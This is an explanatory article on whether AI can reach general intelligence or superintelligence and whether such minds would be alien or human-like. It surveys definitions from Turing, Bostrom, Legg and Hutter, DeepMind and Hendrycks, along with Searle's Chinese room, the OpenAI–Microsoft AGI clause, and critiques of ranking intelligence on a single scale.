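# Whether AI Will Reach General Intelligence or Superintelligence, and Whether Its Mind Will Be Alien or Human-like

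## What the two questions ask

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people need intelligence for, and the term also refers to the machines themselves. For most of the field's history, each machine did one job, such as playing chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means one that far exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether machines can reach either level, and about whether such a machine would think roughly as people do or in a way foreign enough to be called alien.

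People who doubt that a computer could match a human often argue from how unlike a human it is, so the two disputes get confused. That difference alone doesn't settle whether a computer could match a human, since a calculator does arithmetic very differently from a schoolchild and does it better.

### How today's AI comes about

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. Each model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

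In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run a vast body of mostly human-written text through the model in pieces, each a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to each piece that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable. After a huge number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of text. In the process it learns grammar, facts, styles of argument, and a fair amount of mathematics and programming, because it needs them to continue text well.

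In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as a mathematics problem whose answer a program can check or a user's request where people judge the reply. Training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely and the others less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to do the task, so it can find methods that no person ever wrote down, which is relevant to whether AI is a copy of us.

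Developers then run the model as an agent. A surrounding program lets it run code, search the web or operate other software, feeds the results back as more text, and calls the model again for the next step until the job ends. The weights normally stay fixed throughout. Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) explains that ChatGPT does not directly update its core weights in response to what a user types.

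Human intelligence has a different history. Natural selection shaped nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years, in animals that had to find food, avoid predators and reproduce. Each person grows from a single cell, and their brain develops while it is already controlling a body. A child reaches for things, falls over, gets hungry and depends on other people for years before learning to read. During those years the child learns to talk, while also learning about faces and objects and wanting things. People keep learning throughout their lives, and what they have learned is lost when they die unless they have taught it or written it down.

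A model has no such childhood, and anyone who has its weights can copy it completely in an afternoon. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Oxford, told Scienceline that current models also need an enormous amount of data to learn things that humans pick up from very few examples. But people with bodies and an evolutionary past wrote the pretraining text, so the model indirectly picks up some of what these gave human minds. Much of the argument is about how much it picks up.

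### Where the ideas came from

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the English mathematician Alan Turing raised both questions but pursued only one at length. He thought "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and it does well if the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He hoped machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields".

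Turing also saw that the game favours human-like machines. He called it a very strong objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He answered that the objection need not trouble anyone if a machine did manage to play the game well. This resolves the objection for machines that pass, but leaves open how to judge a capable machine that fails because it is bad at pretending to be a person. It also gives little information about how a successful machine works inside.

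Turing's plan for building such a machine resembles modern machine learning. He estimated that about sixty people working at his own rate would need fifty years to program it, so he proposed a quicker method, which was to write a program that simulates a child's mind and have a teacher educate it. Experimenters would try one child machine after another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it.

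Turing expected rewards and punishments to do part of the teaching. He had tried them on a simple machine, with modest success, and noticed that a pupil taught only this way gets no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. The teacher therefore needs a second channel, such as a language. Present practice fits this fairly well. A score at the end of a long attempt carries little information, while a page of text supplies a correction at every word, which is one reason developers pretrain a model before they reward it. Turing also foresaw that the teacher would be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

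Good (1965), a statistician who had been Turing's colleague, gave the classic statement of the idea of a machine beyond human level. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. He believed that designing one would take a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both.

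Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about molecular manufacturing and the risk of war. He applied it to systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. These systems could be modeled on the brain but did not have to be. Gubrud thought they would probably be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and would develop through unexpected forms.

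Whether AI will surpass people and whether its mind will be like ours are separate questions. Good and Gubrud both expected machines to overtake people, but Good looked to the human mind for the design, while Gubrud expected something that would resemble it only loosely. People who think AI will never catch up can also disagree about what it will be like, since such a machine might be a poor imitation of a person or a limited intelligence of some other kind.

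Gubrud's phrase did not spread, and other people later coined it again. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and could not settle on a title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. It appealed partly because it avoided "strong AI", a term that the inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured but that already had a different meaning in philosophy. Goertzel learned only some years later that Gubrud had used the phrase first.

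Machine intelligence beyond the human level came to be called "superintelligence". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. It could take different forms, such as a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community, noting that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term familiar.

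### What people mean by "never"

"AI will never match human intelligence" can mean that such an AI is impossible in principle, that no one could afford to build one, or that current methods can't produce one. People often talk past one another on this subject because they mix up these claims.

In its strongest sense, "never" means impossible in principle, so that no machine of the relevant kind could do it, however large it was or however long it ran. Turing was mainly attacking this claim. He wrote that he was asking whether imaginable computers would do well at his game, not whether the computers of 1950 would. He could point out that a single digital computer, with enough storage and speed, can mimic any machine that moves by definite steps through a finite number of states. He admitted that the nervous system is not such a machine. He argued only that a digital computer need not reproduce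 the brain's exact behaviour to give the right sort of answers, and that an interrogator could not exploit the difference.

A more modest claim is that AGI is possible but beyond practical reach, because "enough storage and speed" may be more than anyone could build. Similarly, a computer could in principle play perfect chess by working through every line of play to its end, but no computer that anyone could build would ever finish. A critic who argues that AGI is out of reach in this sense has to identify which resource would be insufficient, whether time, energy, data or money, and explain how human brains manage with so little.

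Other critics mean only that present methods will not produce AGI. Millière told Scienceline that the missing pieces include continual learning, which is the ability to keep learning from new experience without losing earlier knowledge, and better ways to learn from sparse data. Someone can be sure that today's training methods will stall without these and still expect AGI within a decade by another route. Headlines often misreport this view as a claim that AGI will never arrive.

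The same evidence can matter a great deal for one of these claims and very little for another. If a model in 2026 fails at something a small child can do, that is evidence against present methods, or perhaps only against that model, but it is almost no evidence that all machines must fail. A demonstration that a machine could in principle do everything a brain does would not reduce the engineers' doubts. A working AGI would show that AGI is possible both in principle and in practice, but it would prove the critics of present methods wrong only if those methods had produced it.

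### What people mean by "alien"

An intelligence can be alien to humans in its origin, mechanism, pattern of abilities, goals or experience, and it may be alien in one of these respects but quite familiar in another.

An AI model's origin is easy to classify as alien, because engineers trained it and it has no parents, species or infancy. Nobody disputes these facts, but people disagree about how far training on human writing makes up for them.

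Comparing mechanisms takes more care. Computers and nerves both use electricity, but Turing called this similarity very superficial, because Charles Babbage had planned an entirely mechanical universal computer in the nineteenth century, and because chemistry matters at least as much as electricity in the nervous system. He advised anyone looking for real similarities to look for mathematical analogies of function. By that standard, silicon and cells could be closely similar if they carry out similar computations. Finding out whether they do requires experiments on both brains and models.

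A mind can also be alien or human-like in what it finds easy and what it finds hard. Turing observed that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) use "strange intelligence" for a profile of abilities that does not fit the familiar human pattern, with superhuman performance in some domains, subhuman performance in others, and occasional surprising errors that few humans would make.

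Goals are another separate matter, since two equally able lawyers can argue opposite sides of a case. An AI might reason in recognisably human steps towards something no human has ever wanted, or pursue ordinary human goals through steps nobody can follow. Observers who see only its performance may be unable to tell which kind of AI they have.

Experience concerns whether there is anything it is like to be the system, and if so, whether it resembles being a person. Turing touched on this when he joked that it would be idiotic to build a machine to enjoy strawberries and cream. But he thought the lack of such pleasures would make it harder for people and machines to be friends in the way that people are with one another.

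### Intelligence and consciousness

People easily confuse questions about experience with questions about ability. In most of this debate, "intelligence" means a system's ability to solve problems, learn, and reach goals in varied circumstances. Consciousness concerns whether the system feels anything while doing so. The best-known thought experiment about computers and minds shows why the two questions need separate answers.

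In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but people outside give him batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching some symbols to others purely by shape. He follows the rules and hands back more symbols. Unknown to him, the writing contains a story and questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are the answers. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, and therefore that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

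Searle aimed this at what he called "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying minds. He thought that brains are machines that think, and that an artificial machine could think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

An obvious reply is that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. If someone insists that a part of him understands it without his knowing, Searle objects that the only evidence for this is the man's correct answers, and whether correct answers are enough is the point in dispute. That objection is fair, but the man's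 sincere report that he understands nothing doesn't settle the question either, because it is a report only about himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a counter-example by the philosopher David Cole, who imagines that each of his neurons is conscious. The neurons would wrongly find it implausible that their joint activity understands English.

Searle grants at the outset that the Chinese room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, and his argument depends on this. If he is right, a machine could match human performance at every task without understanding any of it, so his argument does not limit what AI can do.

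Searle's original 1980 argument was about understanding. By 2010, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was saying that its conclusion also applied to consciousness, which the 1980 text does not directly support. People who reject his link between understanding and consciousness can hold that a program might understand language without being conscious, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

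Several of the people who framed the debate about machine intelligence deliberately kept consciousness out of it. Turing agreed that consciousness is mysterious but did not think the mystery had to be solved before his question could be answered. Gubrud wrote that his systems need not be "conscious", and Bostrom left the point open. Whether AI can equal or surpass human intelligence is likewise a question about ability, and consciousness matters to it only if some of the abilities depend on being conscious.

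## How AGI and superintelligence are defined

People disagree about which humans AGI has to match, on which tasks, and how to test for it. These details matter because AI doesn't improve at everything together. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call today's leading models "jagged" because they reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. A jagged system can meet one definition of AGI but not another.

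### The Legg–Hutter score

In 2007 Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a definition of intelligence that does not mention humans. They started from the idea that an intelligent agent does well in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a sum:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning a complete rule for what to do next after any history of observations and rewards.
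- $\mu$ is one environment, which answers each action with a new observation and a reward. A game, a maze and a stock market could all be environments.
- $E$ is the set of all computable environments, those that a computer program could run.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
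- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the result, is the agent's intelligence.

Suppose that only three environments existed, with the made-up values below. (Real programs would be much longer than this.)

| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a coin that always lands heads | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
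| Guessing a light that alternates between red and green | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Playing a small board game | 5 | 1/32 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The generalist scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.4/32, or about 0.338. The specialist scores 0.2/4 + 0.2/8 + 1.0/32, or about 0.106. The generalist's score is about three times as high, even though the specialist perfectly plays the only one of the three games that a person might find hard.

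The weights are needed partly because there are infinitely many computable environments, and the sum stays finite only if most of them count for very little. But the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. In a language that made the board game a 2-bit program and the coin a 5-bit one, the specialist would win by 0.281 to 0.228. Changing the language alters complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, but that can be enough to reverse a ranking.

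Nobody can calculate the score of a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an environment. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) therefore use the score only as a guide in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter. They describe intelligence as a continuum, with AGI some way along it, superintelligence further on, and AIXI at the far end. AIXI is a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score, and no computer can run it exactly. They also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with the whole procedure that produces a language model, including the training, rather than with the finished model.

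The formula does not define a human-level score. Resembling a human does not raise an agent's score either, so an agent with a completely alien mind could score very well. Other researchers deny that there is any general intelligence to measure.

### Defining AGI by work

OpenAI's 2018 charter takes a more practical approach and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition needs no theory of intelligence, and it concerns something governments and employers already try to measure.

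This definition is less exact than it looks, though. "Most" could refer to the number of jobs, the hours worked or the wages paid. The wording also doesn't exclude physical work, so a system that excels at desk work might fail because it cannot lay bricks or wash a patient. Automation also changes the value of work. If a machine makes a service almost free, that service may stop counting as a large share of valuable work, and the test would then depend on the work people still do. Genewein and colleagues note that people become more capable with better technology and education, so the human performance used for comparison changes too.

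Paraphrases change the definition further. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's public definition as a system that performs most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a human, which leaves out physical work and requires the system only to match humans, not outperform them. METR's *AGI*, a short survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes definitions based only on economic results, such as 100 billion dollars in profits or growth of 10 per cent in world output. METR itself uses the term only for AI that can do nearly all desk work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that take months. A system that outperformed ordinary workers at most jobs could meet the charter's definition well before it met METR's.

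### DeepMind's levels and faculties

In 2023, *Levels of AGI*, a paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed replacing the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance, and the other is whether a system is narrow or general. "Emerging" systems match unskilled humans. "Competent" systems reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" systems the 90th, and "Virtuoso" systems the 99th. "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. A chess program can be Superhuman but narrow, while the chatbots of 2023, including ChatGPT, were general but only Emerging. The scheme treats autonomy, meaning how much a system does without supervision, separately.

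The levels describe what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out the principles behind them. Under these principles, AGI must be able to learn new skills but does not need to be conscious. A body makes a system more general but is not required. Tests should use tasks that people value in the real world.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected in 2025 that generality comes in degrees too, and proposed five levels of it based on how many domains a system has mastered. This seems right, since few systems are either confined to one task or good at nearly all of them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also criticises the scheme for not fully specifying how percentiles translate into levels, and for lacking a settled procedure for choosing the tests or revising the levels.

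Definitions also differ in which people they compare a system with. The 2023 levels use adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing would be compared with that of people literate and fluent in English. Genewein and colleagues cite the Competent level when they define AGI, but describe it as roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. These two standards can differ greatly. Most adults cannot program, so a system with very little programming skill could beat the median adult but not the median programmer.

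Google DeepMind's next attempt, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), draws on psychology and divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

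Testers would give an AI system several tasks for each faculty, keeping the questions private so that the system could not have seen them in training. They would also give the tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The system's result on each faculty is the percentage of those people it beats, and the ten results make up its profile. A system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten has matched at least half the sample. If it reached the 99th percentile on all ten, it would match almost anyone in the sample, although Burnell and colleagues would still want to investigate further before drawing conclusions.

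The profiles in their paper describe hypothetical systems. The researchers think existing tests are not good enough to score real systems reliably, with large gaps in how they cover metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

Burnell and colleagues would test a model together with the instructions, tools and memory-management software that now come with it. They admit that this resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. The surrounding software can make a very large difference to the score. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.71 per cent on the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 98.55 per cent with software that OpenAI supplied.

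### Learning what nobody has taught

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that high skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by supplying enough training data or building the knowledge in by hand. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. If two systems reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after fifty rounds and the other after five million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, quotes Chollet's definition of AGI as a system that can "efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data".

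Language models are hard to judge by Chollet's definition because people disagree about what pretraining is. If it counts as experience, a model has had vastly more of it than any child and has learned inefficiently. If it is instead the counterpart of evolution, which gives a newborn animal much of what it needs, then a model that picks up a new task from three examples in a conversation looks like a quick learner. But the definition also adjusts for prior knowledge, so what the model gained from pretraining would still have to be discounted, and it is hard to decide by how much.

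Joscha Bach, another researcher who used the term AGI early on, applies a similar standard. He told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested a test of whether a system can get beyond its training data. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that the test would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Einstein completed the theory in 1915, so the system could not simply recall it. The ingredients were available by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifted in a way that Newton's theory did not explain.

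The experiment would be hard to run cleanly because someone would have to keep every later hint out of the training text, including the footnotes in modern editions of old books. The surviving text from before 1912 is also tiny compared with current pretraining datasets, so a failure might only show that the system had too little training data. Almost no human could pass the test either. It still fits Hassabis's own definition of AGI, which Toner quotes as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", because those include Einstein's. But it doesn't fit the median-human standard that Genewein and colleagues use at the same company, since a system could comfortably meet that standard without coming close to discovering general relativity.

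### An AGI score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure AGI with a number. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of data on how people's results on different mental tests correlate. The theory divides mental ability into broad abilities, such as reasoning, and many narrow ones within them. Most major intelligence tests follow it at least loosely.

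The score has ten parts, each worth 10 per cent, and each part divides its points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for theory of mind (working out what others believe), one for planning and one for adaptation. One theory-of-mind question describes a can of Pringles with mouldy crisps inside. Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till, and the system must say whether she is likely to know about the mould. The adaptation test is a card game in which the player must infer an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". The tasks are examples rather than a fixed exam, so anyone can check a system by hand or use better tests as they appear.

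| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

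The total rose by 30 points in about two years, and a third of the rise came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, such as recalling the next day what a user had told them, and zero out of four for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements.

A score of 57 per cent does not mean that a system is 57 per cent of the way to AGI. The equal weights were chosen to reward breadth, and the points do not measure how hard the remaining abilities are to build. A system could also score 90 per cent while being unable to form a lasting memory, a condition that would leave a person needing constant help. The profile that Burnell and colleagues recommend is better in this respect, because a strength in one faculty cannot hide a weakness in another.

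The score is also capped at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a later model could not score higher in that subject even if it solved problems no mathematician could. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this limit because they wanted to measure whether an AI has the abilities that educated people commonly have, not its economic value or any talents beyond that level.

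ChatGPT in 2023, when its best model was GPT-4, shows how much the definitions differ. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that year that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. On DeepMind's grid, ChatGPT was Emerging AGI, the lowest of the five levels. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27 out of 100, and it did not outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality and level of intelligence are independent; a pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. On that view, a system can be general even if it performs poorly, whereas most of the other definitions also require it to perform well.

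### Where superintelligence begins

Bostrom's 1998 definition compared a superintelligence with the best individual human brains, and the top level of DeepMind's 2023 grid makes a similar comparison. Genewein and colleagues use a much stricter definition, which requires a system to exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. This excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold, DeepMind's systems for playing Go and predicting protein shapes, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

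For comparison, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem, a group about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. A superintelligence would have to beat such groups reliably, in a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use only the technology and knowledge of 2010, because without some such limit the experts could in theory match any machine by first building a superintelligence of their own and giving it the problem.

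A single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies of a program working in parallel, so it is fairer to compare it with organisations than with individuals. But this high bar leaves a wide gap between the two definitions. A system at expert level in every field would fall in that gap. It would surpass any living person, since nobody is an expert in everything, and Genewein and colleagues concede that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, but they give it no name. People who argue about whether superintelligence is near may be picturing this system or the much stronger one, and the answer depends heavily on which they mean.

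Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition by "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. They rejected it, partly because this bar might be much higher still. People working with a powerful AI may be able to contribute something long after the AI has surpassed unaided humans. They also thought the name was misleading, because even if humans could add no useful thinking, they would still be needed to use the system to produce things that humans find worthwhile.

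### When money depended on the wording

For almost seven years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on what AGI meant. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and under their agreement it would lose those rights once OpenAI achieved AGI, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). The contract later became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that it used the definition in OpenAI's charter almost word for word.

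The charter's definition of AGI, written for a mission statement, now determined who owned what. OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, and Fortune reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies had added a financial test. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. That test is easier to apply than the charter's, but it has little to do with general intelligence, since a narrow product that sold extremely well could pass it.

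The companies changed the arrangement on October 28, 2025, to require an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 regardless, and would cover models built after AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement on February 27, 2026, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026).

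Two months later, on April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement without the clause. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence lasts through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. The companies had billions of dollars at stake and good reason to want a workable definition of AGI, but they ended up using calendar dates. The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause had been dropped. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed this in September. While welcoming journalists to "the AGI era", he said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

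On September 29, 2026, an executive order directed US federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). As the government uses it, Bostrom's term now also covers ordinary software such as spam filters. The order did not change the legal definition of AI.

### Whether to give up the term

Toner thinks people should stop using the term "AGI". She compares it to a cloud, which looks like one object from far away but is a spread of separate points from the inside. In the early 2000s, when every AI system did one narrow job, the term usefully indicated a direction. Today's systems meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others, so people hear the same word and think of different things. Serious people announced that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026,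 while others still put it a decade or more away, and Toner's complaint is that the two groups may not actually disagree.

One proposal is that people name the specific event they care about. It might be AI fully automating AI research, which could set off very rapid progress. It might be AI becoming as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive and permanent job losses. Or it might be AI no longer needing humans to supply its energy and chips. These events could happen years apart, and each calls for different preparations.

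Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has replied that a goal can be real even if its boundary is vague. No exact point separates foothills from mountains, for example, but a climber at the summit is clearly on a mountain. A system that beat 99 per cent of people on all ten of DeepMind's faculties, learned unfamiliar skills as quickly as a person, and did most paid work better than the people now doing it would be AGI on nearly any of these definitions. Whether machines can ever get that far is therefore a clear question, even if nobody can say exactly when they will have done so.

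Toner has the stronger case about announcements, forecasts and contracts, where people need to know whether a line has been crossed, and the history of the Microsoft clause supports her. Her alternative term is less convincing. She suggests "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, because it is still distant enough for the word to point in a useful direction, but the US government has since applied the word much more broadly. Irving's point holds for the older question of whether AI can match people at all, because a critic can argue that it never will without knowing exactly where the threshold lies.

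## Whether intelligence can be ranked on one scale

Irving's comparison with a mountain works because height is a single quantity, so any two points can be compared by height. Some philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists deny that intelligence is a single quantity. If they are right, "human-level" is not a point on a scale, and the question of when AI will reach it is badly posed.

### The linear model

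Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against what they call the linear model of intelligence, the assumption that every intelligent being can be ranked, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. On that scale, a chess program ranks below humans because it does only one thing, AGI ranks level with them, and superintelligence ranks above them. Forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" also depend on the scale, because a curve of growing intelligence must plot a single quantity.

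They call the human standard on this scale shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled. It shifts because people regarded mastery of chess as a peak of human intellect until machines achieved it, then decided it was not enough. It is vague because nobody knows how to weigh strengths against weaknesses. One way of dividing and weighting cognitive tasks might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible one might give a very different number. It is arguably unprincipled because apes presumably have general intelligence too, yet nobody uses them as the standard. Humans learn languages easily but have a small working memory and struggle with abstract logic, so a test built around their strengths is biased in their favour.

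The complaint that the tests keep shifting is the weakest of these. People who dropped chess as a test may have learned from chess programs that a machine can play superbly and do nothing else, which is a reasonable ground for changing the test. The vagueness is harder to remove, because each new test adds another result to weigh.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a single measurable capacity lies behind good performance everywhere. Picking out objects in a cluttered room, for example, takes very complex processing, and it is unclear whether that ability belongs together with solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out of general intelligence would exclude a large part of most people's thinking, while including it means deciding how much it counts. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but they think any single score for it is arbitrary, as the Legg–Hutter score's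 dependence on the choice of programming language suggests.

### Savant systems and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls chatbots "savant systems" because they far exceed people at some tasks and fall short at others, such as counting. She uses "strict AGI" for an AI that behaves just like a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. Today's chatbots would have to get worse at several things to qualify. Schneider therefore sees no reason to expect strict AGI to come before superintelligence, and warns that anyone waiting for a machine that acts just like a human could be caught off guard.

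That warning holds even if intelligence does lie on one scale, since two systems can reach the same level in different ways. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that the scale has well-defined intermediate levels or a well-defined top. Instead of ranking AI as narrow, general or superintelligent, they would ask how similar it is to us. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts like us on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it also does so by the same mechanisms. AI is strange to the extent that it neither acts like us nor uses the same mechanisms.

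They also predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture from ours, which makes a superintelligence that is better at virtually everything unlikely. This does not follow from the rest of their argument. A different architecture is a reason to expect AI's abilities to be uneven, but even its weakest abilities could exceed ours, as a calculator's do in arithmetic.

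### What a silly mistake proves

If AI is a strange intelligence, even a very capable system will sometimes fail at something that looks easy. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that nobody sees a difference, and the program will confidently mislabel it. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues concluded in 2015 that such programs were a "Potemkin village", working on ordinary pictures but failing on unusual ones. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns that people cannot see in the images.

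Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a mistake no human would make reveals a blind spot but does not, on its own, show that a system lacks great general ability. Optical illusions fool people in ways that might look ridiculous to a creature immune to them, yet nobody takes this as proof that humans are unintelligent.

The same reasoning applies to successes. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, skill at these tests may go along with broader abilities, but that link may not hold in language models, so a model's high score does not prove that it has the other abilities a person with that score would probably have.

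The qualification "on its own" matters because failing at many unrelated tasks does count against a system's generality, which is the range of things it can do. A rare blind spot may also determine whether a hospital should use a system, whatever it implies about intelligence.

### Whether humans are general

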